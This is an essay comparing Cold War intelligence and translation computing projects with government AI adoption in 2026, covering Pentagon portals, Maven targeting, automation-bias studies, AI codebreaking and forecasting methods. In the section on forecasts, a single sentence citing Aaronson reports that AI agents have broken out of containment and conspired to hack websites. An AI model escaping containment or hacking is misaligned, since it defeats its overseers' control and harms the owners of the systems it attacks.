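A project with a fixed, visible goal seems easier to stop, whoever reviews it. NOMAD had the clearest test of failure, because the contractor had promised a machine and had not built one, and it ended soonest, after less than three years. Translation researchers had no delivery date, and their sponsors had never agreed on what counted as usable English. Trailblazer's goals changed as it passed between divisions, so for years its managers could describe missed targets as revised ones.

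The comparison is rough because a field of research is harder to end than a contract. Some sponsors of translation research stopped paying before ALPAC reported. NSA may also have cancelled other projects early, and the public would probably never have heard of them.

A clearer advantage of open review was that other people could check the reviewers' work. Anyone could recalculate ALPAC's figures, find the mistakes and see how much they mattered. The public can't do that with the Trailblazer audit because so much of the text is missing. ALPAC could also compare the Air Force's machine with an outside translation service. NSA's reviewers had fewer alternatives to compare, and the managers who had rejected one of them, ThinThread, were also running its rival, Trailblazer.

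Secret review could also be risky for the people who started it. In 2007, FBI agents investigating press leaks searched the homes of all four people who had complained about Trailblazer. Prosecutors charged none of them, but the searches gave other employees reason to be wary of complaining.

SHAMROCK did what NSA wanted for most of the time it ran, so no technical review would have ended it. Within the agency, only the director, the deputy director and one lower-level manager were responsible for it. Two people held the manager's job in 23 years, and neither knew what NSA did with the telegrams. According to NSA's *Time of Investigations Part 1*, the Senate committee at first planned to investigate only the CIA, and turned to NSA after committee staff came across references to SHAMROCK while searching documents.

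## Do the same patterns appear in governments' use of AI today?

NSA chose Trailblazer before anyone had built it, whereas officials who buy AI today can usually try the product first. At the Pentagon, GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models, opened to staff in December 2025. By the following September, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). James Mazol, a senior research official, estimated that about half a million people used generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, nearly every day.

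Daily use by one employee in six counts as adoption, though many of the others may have tried the portal once and left. The totals are less reliable, because in the same week *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure larger than Mazol's count of everyone who had ever used the portal. Officials may have been counting different things.

The largest difference from the Cold War is that the machines can now do much of the work. Translation programs of the 1960s could not do what their sponsors had been promised. Current models write working software, summarise long documents and have found new attacks on ciphers. They also make errors that look just like correct results, so an agency's main problem is now detecting those errors.

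### Exercises and showcases

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to use computers to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines images and other data to help officers find targets. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats the best-known claim for the system, that twenty people using it in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war.

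The corps had tried out the system mostly in exercises, whose planners choose the terrain, season and targets. Those choices appear to affect the system's accuracy considerably. According to figures Bloomberg published in early 2024, soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, but Maven's rate fell to about 30 percent in snow. The software has probably improved since.

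In 2026 American forces used Maven extensively in the war against Iran. Drawing on press reports, Kahn and colleagues write that commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and that such systems helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Like the old efficiency report on HARVEST, these accounts measure speed, but they don't show how many of the targets the software identified correctly.

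Some office software is also showcased in unusually favourable conditions. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that helps units such as the 82nd Airborne Division streamline their work with the portal. Results from a unit with visiting specialists may not carry over to an office that gets access to the software without such help.

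Even so, Maven has gone far beyond the Georgetown-IBM demonstration. It works on images that nobody prepared for it, and officers relied on it in a real war. It is unclear how often it is wrong in those conditions, and the Pentagon is better placed than anyone to publish the error rate.

### Who estimates the need?

In July 2024 the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, estimated that AI could save a fifth of public-sector workers' time. It used GPT-4, an AI model, to judge which of nearly 20,000 job tasks AI could do. Much of the institute's money comes from Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, which sells the computing that AI runs on. The institute says it keeps its intellectual independence from donors, but the arrangement recalls the survey that IBM commissioned around 1960, which found a need for fifty times as much translation.

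In a trial during the last three months of 2024, the Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 British civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6 percent of a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes, less than a third of what the institute had predicted. The comparison is a little unfair, because the institute also counted software and equipment that offices did not yet have, and models have improved a great deal since 2024. Even so, the trial provided a figure to compare with the estimate, whereas in 1960 Congress had only the survey.

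Agencies can now track what their staff use instead of guessing what they might want, but use is still an imperfect measure of need. ALPAC remarked that people always want more of something free, and Pentagon staff pay nothing to use GenAI.mil. The department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has also encouraged people to use the portal, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026).

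Someone has to pay for the computing that AI uses. Harper reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said, "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity." Stanley wanted the department to match the size of a model to the task. If a department charged each office for its AI queries, it would quickly learn which ones the staff thought were worth paying for.

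Cyber defence is closer to the old pattern. In June 2026 allied intelligence officials warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems were months rather than years away, and urged organisations to use AI in their defences, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Their statement named no company, but the companies that sell the most capable models also run many of the tests of what those models can do in an attack, so they supply much of the evidence for buying their own products. An agency can check this evidence by having a model attack a copy of its own network, whereas nobody could have checked a forecast of three billion words a year that way.

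### "Unilateral disarmament"

Stanley also rejected calls to slow AI development. "Unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach," he said in September 2026, as Graham reported. In 1960, Dostert and the CIA made much the same argument about Soviet translation research.

The phrase treats AI as a weapon that a rival will have whether or not America does. That is a sensible way to think about a model that can find holes in an enemy's networks, but a poor reason to rush a model into an office that writes memos, where the department loses little by testing for another three months. Stanley was responding to a proposal to slow down development, and his argument works better against that proposal than as a reason to deploy every product quickly.

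American officials know much more about their rival's AI today than they did in the Cold War, when they had little evidence of what Soviet machines could do. Chinese companies now publish some of their best models for anyone to download, and American researchers give them the same tests as American models. The results don't show what Chinese agencies keep to themselves or how well China's armed forces use what they have, but outsiders can use them to check claims about the gap between the two countries, and sometimes to refute them.

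### What checking costs

Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 Copilot licences in the last three months of 2024. It asked users how much time the assistant had saved them and, for a small number of tasks, compared the work of people with and without it. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis, although users had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on it. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive, but they had collected little data on that question.

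The results for slides resemble ALPAC's finding that post-editing took as long, on average, as translating from scratch. Copilot's results were more mixed, and the gains on summaries seem to have been real. A department that had relied only on users' impressions would have rolled out the assistant for data analysis too.

Summaries from a better model still take time to check, and the checking can be harder to justify because it finds fewer errors. Suppose a reviewer spends five minutes on each of 100 summaries and notices half of the serious errors. If 30 summaries contain one such error each, the reviewer works for a little over eight hours and catches 15. If a better model makes only two such errors, the reviewer works just as long, catches one and misses the other. A manager will then be tempted to stop the checks, but whether that is wise depends on what the summaries are used for.

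It also depends on who suffers from the mistake. Hale reports that Pentagon officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress. If the writer checks such a report carelessly, any mistake will mislead the legislators who are supposed to supervise the department, and they may have no other source.

Targeting raises the same problem on a larger scale. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives an example in which people find 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. If an officer needed two hours to examine each target properly, 50 targets would keep about a dozen officers busy full time. An army that planned for two or three officers would have to leave targets unexamined or spend much less time on each. Shereshevsky, who teaches law at the University of Haifa, also worries that a large supply of lawful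 targets could lead to far greater destruction without anyone breaking the law, because armies have often held back partly for lack of targets.

In some fields, machines can now do much of the checking, which was never possible with translation in the 1960s. Programmers can run new code against a set of tests. Mathematicians can write a proof in a form that a computer verifies line by line, leaving a specialist to confirm only that the theorem as written is the one people care about. Intelligence summaries have no equivalent check, so someone still has to read the original documents.

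### Who tests, and when?

The Pentagon added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil in August 2026 after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). It added xAI's Grok at the same time, and 3 million people were eligible to use the two tools (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). Security testing mainly checks for data leaks and break-ins, so a model can pass and still misstate a regulation or invent a reference.

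The department has also reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut of about half in the staff of its operational test office, which Congress created in 1983 so that people outside a weapons programme would judge whether the weapon worked. The office was the obvious body to determine how often a system like Maven is wrong in the field, although it never had the main responsibility for testing office software.

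Civilian agencies have to publish lists of their AI systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2025 that eleven agencies listed 282 uses of generative AI in 2024, up from 32 in 2023. Intelligence agencies are exempt, and the Pentagon does not have to list individual systems. Outsiders can therefore learn more about civilian agencies' AI than about the AI used by the organisations that once ran HARVEST and the Mark II. Even a full list would not show how often the systems make errors.

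Researchers have been slow to test the safeguard that officials mention most often, having a person review the machine's work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI for intelligence from public sources, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible use. The only directly relevant evidence it cites is a study in which ten expert reviewers accepted fabricated reports on cyber threats as often as authentic ones. With so few reviewers, the study points to a possible problem but can't reliably measure its size.

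Some evaluations now come sooner. ALPAC reported twelve years after the first federal grants for machine translation, whereas the Department for Business and Trade published its findings eight months after its trial ended. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If he is right, the US government now looks for dangers earlier than it did with any Cold War computer. But he gives no details of the tests, and a model that is safe to release may still be a bad choice for a particular office.

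### Too much trust or too little?

Experiments on how people respond to machine advice in national-security decisions are fairly new. In the study usually cited, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to accept bad advice, and this tendency levelled off among the best informed.

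In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university. Each participant learned to recognise an aircraft by its wings and tail, practised five times, and then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more pictures. After most pictures, a supposed teammate recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. The table covers advice from the algorithm in the easier rounds, where participants could have checked it against the picture.

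| Measure | Public sample | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI advice was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were clearly better at resisting bad advice. Training may explain this, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the groups also differed in other ways. The public sample scored barely above chance during practice, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. A large gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they could not adjust for the three years between the surveys, when chatbots became familiar to almost everyone.

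Kahn and colleagues call the last row "algorithm aversion", an unjustified distrust of automated advice, and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups. They probably overstate how common it was. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 trials with advice. The percentages are based on 516, nearly all of them, so the row apparently includes cadets who were right the first time, were told the algorithm agreed and kept their answer. The researchers do acknowledge that they could not separate distrust from confidence in one's own first answer.

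The cadets also changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. It made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' greater trust in tested advisers as good calibration, and an army should want it if the description is true. But in the experiment the advice was right equally often either way, so the description was no guide to its accuracy. Officers who rely on a system's test record can be badly misled if the tests were easy or never took place.

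Israeli researchers Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky used a more realistic task in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a close replica of a military targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave more detail about the evidence. Shereshevsky writes that they found no automation bias, but warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

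These results seem to conflict with press reports from 2024 that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds approving each target from Lavender, a system that suggested suspected militants in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the outcome reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. A reader who commented on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) suggested that the participants may have acted differently because they knew researchers were watching. The experiment also compared trust in a machine with trust in a person, and officers could trust the machine less than a colleague but still approve too many of its targets.

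Officers in a war act on orders as well as instinct. If commanders set a daily quota or tell staff to accept any score above a threshold, the organisation is overtrusting the system even if every officer has doubts. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about operating procedures. A survey can't easily reproduce such pressure. It also can't show how trust changes over months of use, although medical and other research that Kahn and colleagues cite gives some indication, since people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

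The biggest difference from the 1960s is how often users see obvious errors. Readers of the Mark II's output found phrases like "cages of different fabrics" on the first page, so they knew it was unreliable. An analyst using a current model may not see such an obvious error for weeks. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a 2023 survey that asked officers at two American war colleges what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. Their answers are useful to designers, but few of the officers could have had long experience by then with a system that was nearly always right.

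Too little trust can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### Companies that break codes

Computer companies once built machines for NSA's codebreakers, and in 2026 AI companies began making codebreaking discoveries themselves. That July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found using one of its models. The first significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The second was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack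 affected any system in use.

The findings that alarmed the government remain secret. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers were testing unreleased models when they found the weaknesses, and they promptly reported them to the government. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers.

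In VandeHei's less formal account, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making progress much faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause the work, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

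NSA's position is unclear. *NSA Weighs Limits on AI Cryptography Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the agency was considering restrictions. The next day, the agency said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Both the Reuters report and the agency's statement could be true, since pausing one line of research would hardly slow AI as a whole.

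If NSA did ask, its relationship with industry has changed a great deal. It had paid for HARVEST and LIGHTNING, but now it was apparently asking companies to hold back work that it had not commissioned and could not simply cancel. The request wouldn't prove that the companies know more about codebreaking than NSA, which may have already known about these weaknesses and kept them secret, as GCHQ did with public key cryptography. But NSA has lost much of its control over who else finds such weaknesses.

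Both sides of the argument about a pause can cite rivalry with China. The companies point out that other countries have laboratories too, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Officials who fear theft can reply that adversaries cannot steal results that American laboratories have not yet produced. The companies have the stronger argument if foreign researchers are close behind, but not if those researchers are far behind and good at stealing.

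NSA both reads foreign communications and protects American ones, so a weakness that only it knows about helps with the first task and endangers the second. In early December the agency publicly urged a faster move to the new standards and issued specific instructions, which suggests that protection mattered more in this case.

Outsiders cannot check how serious the weaknesses are because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings. That is probably prudent, but it leaves the public relying on two companies that sell the models and on an agency that rarely explains itself. The best evidence available to outsiders is that the companies, which had planned to replace the vulnerable cryptography in their own systems over several years, now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

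## How far can these cases be used to forecast government adoption of AI?

Anthropic and OpenAI gave a date for replacing their vulnerable cryptography, so in 2027 people can check whether they met it. Several Cold War forecasters also named dates, and enough time has passed to judge even the forecasts that had no date.

### Five forecasters, six claims

Dostert's forecast in the table comes from Hutchins, the projection for 1970 from the House Committee on Science and Astronautics, and the last row from the July 1975 issue of NSA's magazine *Cryptolog*. Bar-Hillel has two rows because *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) made separate predictions about machines working alone and machines working with an editor.

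| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Score | Mainly misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: working translation in important areas of several languages | 1957–59 | Rough Russian-English in daily use from 1964 | Missed | Capability |
| Survey for IBM, 1960: the need for translation will outgrow human translators | 1970 | ALPAC found a surplus of translators; in 1976 an Air Force group put useful untranslated Soviet text at 5 to 12 million words a year | Missed | Need |
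| Bar-Hillel, 1960: a machine alone can never match a qualified translator | None | Models now resolve the ambiguities he thought no program could | Wrong, after about sixty years | Capability |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: machine and editor together can soon compete commercially | "Near future" | The Air Force ran such a service from 1964, at a higher price than its contractors charged | Half right | Cost |
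| ALPAC, 1966: no useful unedited translation in prospect | None | Right about finished English for decades, but by the mid-1970s Air Force analysts took about half their pages unedited | Half right | Use |
| NSA reviewer, 1975: a "superintelligent terminal", possibly | 1980–85 | Terminals could search and edit, but not understand ordinary language | Missed | Capability |

Dostert and the NSA reviewer both started from something that worked and assumed that the rest would take a few years. Dostert had his 250 vocabulary items, and the reviewer had techniques that Pentagon-funded projects had recently shown to be feasible.

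The survey misjudged demand because it forecast how much Soviet text would arrive, which is little guide to how much anyone would need to read. The Planning Research Corporation projected that Soviet publishing would grow from 27.7 billion words a year to 63.5 billion by 1970, and that the government's acquisitions would nearly double to 2.5 billion. But it gave the agencies' stated requirement only for 1960.

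Bar-Hillel, remembered as a pessimist about machine translation, underestimated its cost. He estimated that human translation from Russian cost one to three cents a word, and that typing the Russian into a machine would cost up to half a cent. The typing estimate was good, but post-editing, retyping and layout helped bring the Foreign Technology Division's total for machine translation to 3.6 cents a word, above his range for human translation.

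He also doubted that scientists would accept translations below the average human standard, but within a few years scientists at Ispra and Oak Ridge were accepting much worse. ALPAC's readers also underestimated users' willingness to accept poor translations. Nelson (1967), reporting on the committee in *Science*, thought it might give machine translation "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower", but SYSTRAN was in service at the Foreign Technology Division by 1970.

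Still, the pessimists' caution about capability stayed accurate much longer than the optimists' timetables. A sponsor who believed ALPAC in 1966 would have been right for roughly fifty years that machines could not produce finished-quality translation without an editor. Bar-Hillel's mistake was to conclude that nobody would ever find a way because nobody yet knew one. ALPAC stopped just short of that conclusion by ruling out only an "immediate or predictable" prospect.

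Present-day sceptics have had a similar experience in less time. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and other computer scientists said they would start to worry about AI taking over the world when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved Millennium Prize problems. All of that has now happened, and Aaronson complains that many sceptics have simply named a new threshold, a complaint that also applies to optimists who quietly move their deadlines.

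### Starting from past cases

In reference-class forecasting, a forecaster starts from how often similar past cases succeeded, then adjusts for how the new case differs. This corrects the common habit of starting from the plan, which makes almost any project look likely to finish on time. The method needs many comparable cases. Bent Flyvbjerg, who popularised it for public works, had cost records from 258 transport projects.

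With only a few cases, a forecaster can use the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised. If k of n past attempts succeeded, the rule puts the chance that the next one will succeed at:

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely before any cases were observed. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a short run of failures never produces an estimate of zero.

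Two forecasts in the table, Dostert's and the NSA reviewer's, set a date for a machine that could handle language. Both failed, so k is 0 and n is 2, and the rule gives the next such forecast a 25 percent chance of success. But two failures rule out very little. Under the same assumption, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 1 percent to 71 percent (a 95 percent range).

A third case shows how easily the 25 percent estimate can change. At the 1954 demonstration, Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a special translating machine within three to five years, so by January 1959 at the latest. IBM's Mark I was turning *Pravda* into rough English in June 1959, although it came from Gilbert King's work for the Air Force, not the demonstration. The estimate falls to 1/5, or 20 percent, if Hurd's forecast counts as a failure, and rises to 2/5, or 40 percent, if the five-month delay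 is forgiven and it counts as a success.

The choice of reference class can cause even larger errors. Someone might group optimistic and pessimistic predictions together as "forecasts about government language machines" and notice that few came true. The rule would then give equally poor odds to a prediction that AI will draft most American intelligence reports by 2030 and a prediction that it won't, even though one of the two must be right.

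The adjustment is also very large here, because Dostert's program could translate only sentences his team had prepared for, whereas current models routinely translate unfamiliar text. A sensible forecast about current models must therefore rest mostly on evidence about the models themselves, and very little on the 25 percent figure.

### Missing cases and related ones

Famous failed predictions are easier to find than accurate but dull ones. In February 1954 Neil Macdonald wrote in *Computers and Automation* that "a vast amount of work is still needed" before machines could translate more widely. Hutchins includes the remark in his history, but popular accounts more often quote Dostert's forecast of three to five years. In 1946 James Pendergrass predicted, largely correctly, that a general-purpose computer could do the work of the Navy's special codebreaking devices. His forecast seldom comes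 up in arguments about AI hype, because it came true and concerned counting and comparing.

Secrecy removes other cases from the public record, and not at random. The NSA reviewer's article was marked "unclassified", but it appeared in a secret magazine that NSA did not release until 2012. The censors left the article whole but blanked out much of the material around it, including an item on the Warsaw Pact. An agency has good reason to hide a success against a current target, because the target would change its ciphers if it found out. Disclosing an abandoned machine such as NOMAD reveals much less. The public record therefore probably understates how often codebreaking machines worked, though by an unknown amount, because agencies hide embarrassments too.

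The remaining cases are not independent of one another. Bar-Hillel estimated that the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked full-time on machine translation worldwide at the end of 1958. He thought he had probably been the only person spending more than half his time on it in June 1952. In a field this small, one event could influence nearly everything. IBM helped stage the 1954 demonstration and later commissioned the 1960 survey. Soviet researchers said they had started work based on what they learned from the demonstration. Bar-Hillel was answering claims from a Georgetown group, and ALPAC then used Georgetown's output as evidence of failure.

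Statisticians have a formula for how much this kind of overlap costs. If n cases have an average correlation of r, they are worth about as much as this number of independent cases:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3 independent forecasts, or fewer than two. Nobody knows the real correlation, but 0.5 does not seem too high for forecasters who shared sponsors, computers and a language pair.

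### Splitting the question

The question of whether governments will adopt AI combines at least five questions: whether the system can do the work, whether the agency will buy it, whether staff will use it regularly, whether decisions will depend on it, and whether the agency will remedy any failures. The answers varied widely among Cold War machines.

| Machine | Could do the work? | Bought or built? | Regular use? | Decisions relied on it? | Corrected after failure? |
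|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOMAD | No | Ordered, never finished | No | No | Cancelled in under three years |
| HARVEST | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a slow start | Not publicly known | Programmers learned to use it over about five years |
| Mark II | For rough reading | Yes | Yes | Not publicly known | Replaced by SYSTRAN around 1970 |
| RYAN's computer model | Nobody showed that it could predict an attack | Yes | Yes | Not publicly known | No sign of it |

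The cases in the table suggest that an agency can reach one step without passing the one before it. The KGB, for example, used its model for years without evidence that it worked. This is a reason not to forecast adoption by estimating a probability for each step and multiplying them.

A useful forecasting question needs a date, a threshold and a source that can settle it. Three examples:

1. On regular use: will at least one million Pentagon personnel use GenAI.mil on ten or more days in October 2027? Login records would settle it if they count each person once and the department, Congress or an auditor publishes the total by 31 March 2028. If nobody does, the question is void.
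2. On reliance: on 31 December 2028, will US Citizenship and Immigration Services allow an officer to refuse a refugee because of a machine-translated message that no qualified linguist has checked? The manual in force that day would settle it. If the manual is silent or secret, sworn testimony from a responsible official would do.
3. On correction: take the first public report in 2027 or 2028 in which an inspector general or the Government Accountability Office finds that errors by generative AI affected an agency's decisions. Will the agency suspend the tool or add a new check within 180 days? The agency's written response and the auditor's follow-up would settle it.

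The answer to the first question seems more likely to be yes than no, since about half a million people were already using the portal nearly every day in September 2026. HARVEST and the Mark II add almost nothing to that estimate because the portal's own figures are much better evidence. The old cases help more with the third question, because an agency's response to a bad audit still depends on budgets, contracts and managers who have staked their reputations on the tool, much as it did when NSA staff were arguing about the AG-22.

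### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They think such delays can be shortened, and want researchers to work out which parts of testing could be faster.

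Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes a related case, comparing AI to electricity and the internet. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), from the same institute, goes further. It argues that even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, offers no prospect of a truly "post-human bureaucracy".

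On the other side, the podcaster Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research suits machines because researchers can measure whether a change worked, for instance by testing how well a model predicts unseen text. He cites Anthropic's report that its Claude model led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Automated researchers could then make several years of progress in one.

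In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel grants that current models are still worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But he argues that advances on narrow tasks spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to beat the best translation programs of the time, and it turned out to be good at much else.

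If Patel is right, the argument from institutions gets weaker. An office has to reorganise around a limited tool, but it would need to change less for a system that could learn the job as a new recruit does, check other systems' work and draft the new procedures.

Much of this dispute is about AI's capability rather than about institutions. Kapoor and colleagues report that when they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50 percent. Ege Erdil puts it at about 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Two people who accept Erdil's timetable could still disagree about how long a ministry would take to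 use the resulting AI.

The best Cold War evidence for institutional delay is the 109-day wait at the Foreign Technology Division. An instantaneous machine would have shortened it by only about an hour. Although NSA had excellent programmers and plenty of money, it took about five years to make HARVEST worthwhile.

In other cases, delays were short or later shrank. NSA could search RCA Global's telegrams by keyword within about a year of the company's switch to magnetic tape. The Air Force later eliminated much of its 109-day delay by giving analysts unedited machine translations. SYSTRAN's better English probably helped, so better software may have removed a bottleneck that had looked organisational.

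None of these machines could do the work of an editor, a programmer or a manager, so the cases are decent evidence about tools that staff must adapt to, which still describes much government AI in 2026, but poor evidence about the systems Patel expects. Some delays would remain even with those systems. A more capable model can prepare the papers for a security review or a court order, but somebody with legal authority still has to sign them unless the government changes the law.

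Current adoption doesn't settle the question either. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the historian Lee Vinsel told a roundtable of historians that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". That may be true of offices so far, but Patel also expects the disruption to come later, from systems that don't yet exist.

### Objections to historical analogy

Historians have long distrusted lessons of this kind. Ernest May argued in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) that American policymakers tended to use the first parallel that came to mind without looking for others. He and the political scientist Richard Neustadt later advised officials to list both the similarities and the differences between two situations before reasoning from one to the other. RYAN, which was rooted in memories of the German invasion of 1941, shows what can happen when officials skip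 that step.

An analogy can also rest on bad history. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) divides the field's past into summers and winters and asks how to prevent the next winter. It says that ALPAC and the British Lighthill report mainly targeted AI research, mostly work on neural networks, but ALPAC evaluated only translation. The paper is dated December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, and the largest AI investment boom in history followed.

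The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers chess programs, protein models, machine translation and face matching, and she thinks lumping them together is part of the marketing. If she is right, past government AI projects don't form a reference class, and a success rate for them would be meaningless.

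Her objection is a good reason not to pool the cases by technology. A glass disc of Russian words has almost nothing in common with a language model. But forecasts about adoption and trust are partly about buyers, so a forecaster could instead group cases by the buyer's position, such as whether the people who used the output could check it. The group in which they couldn't would include RYAN's computer model, which hardly anyone would call AI, and would exclude a modern AI system that writes proofs for another program to verify.
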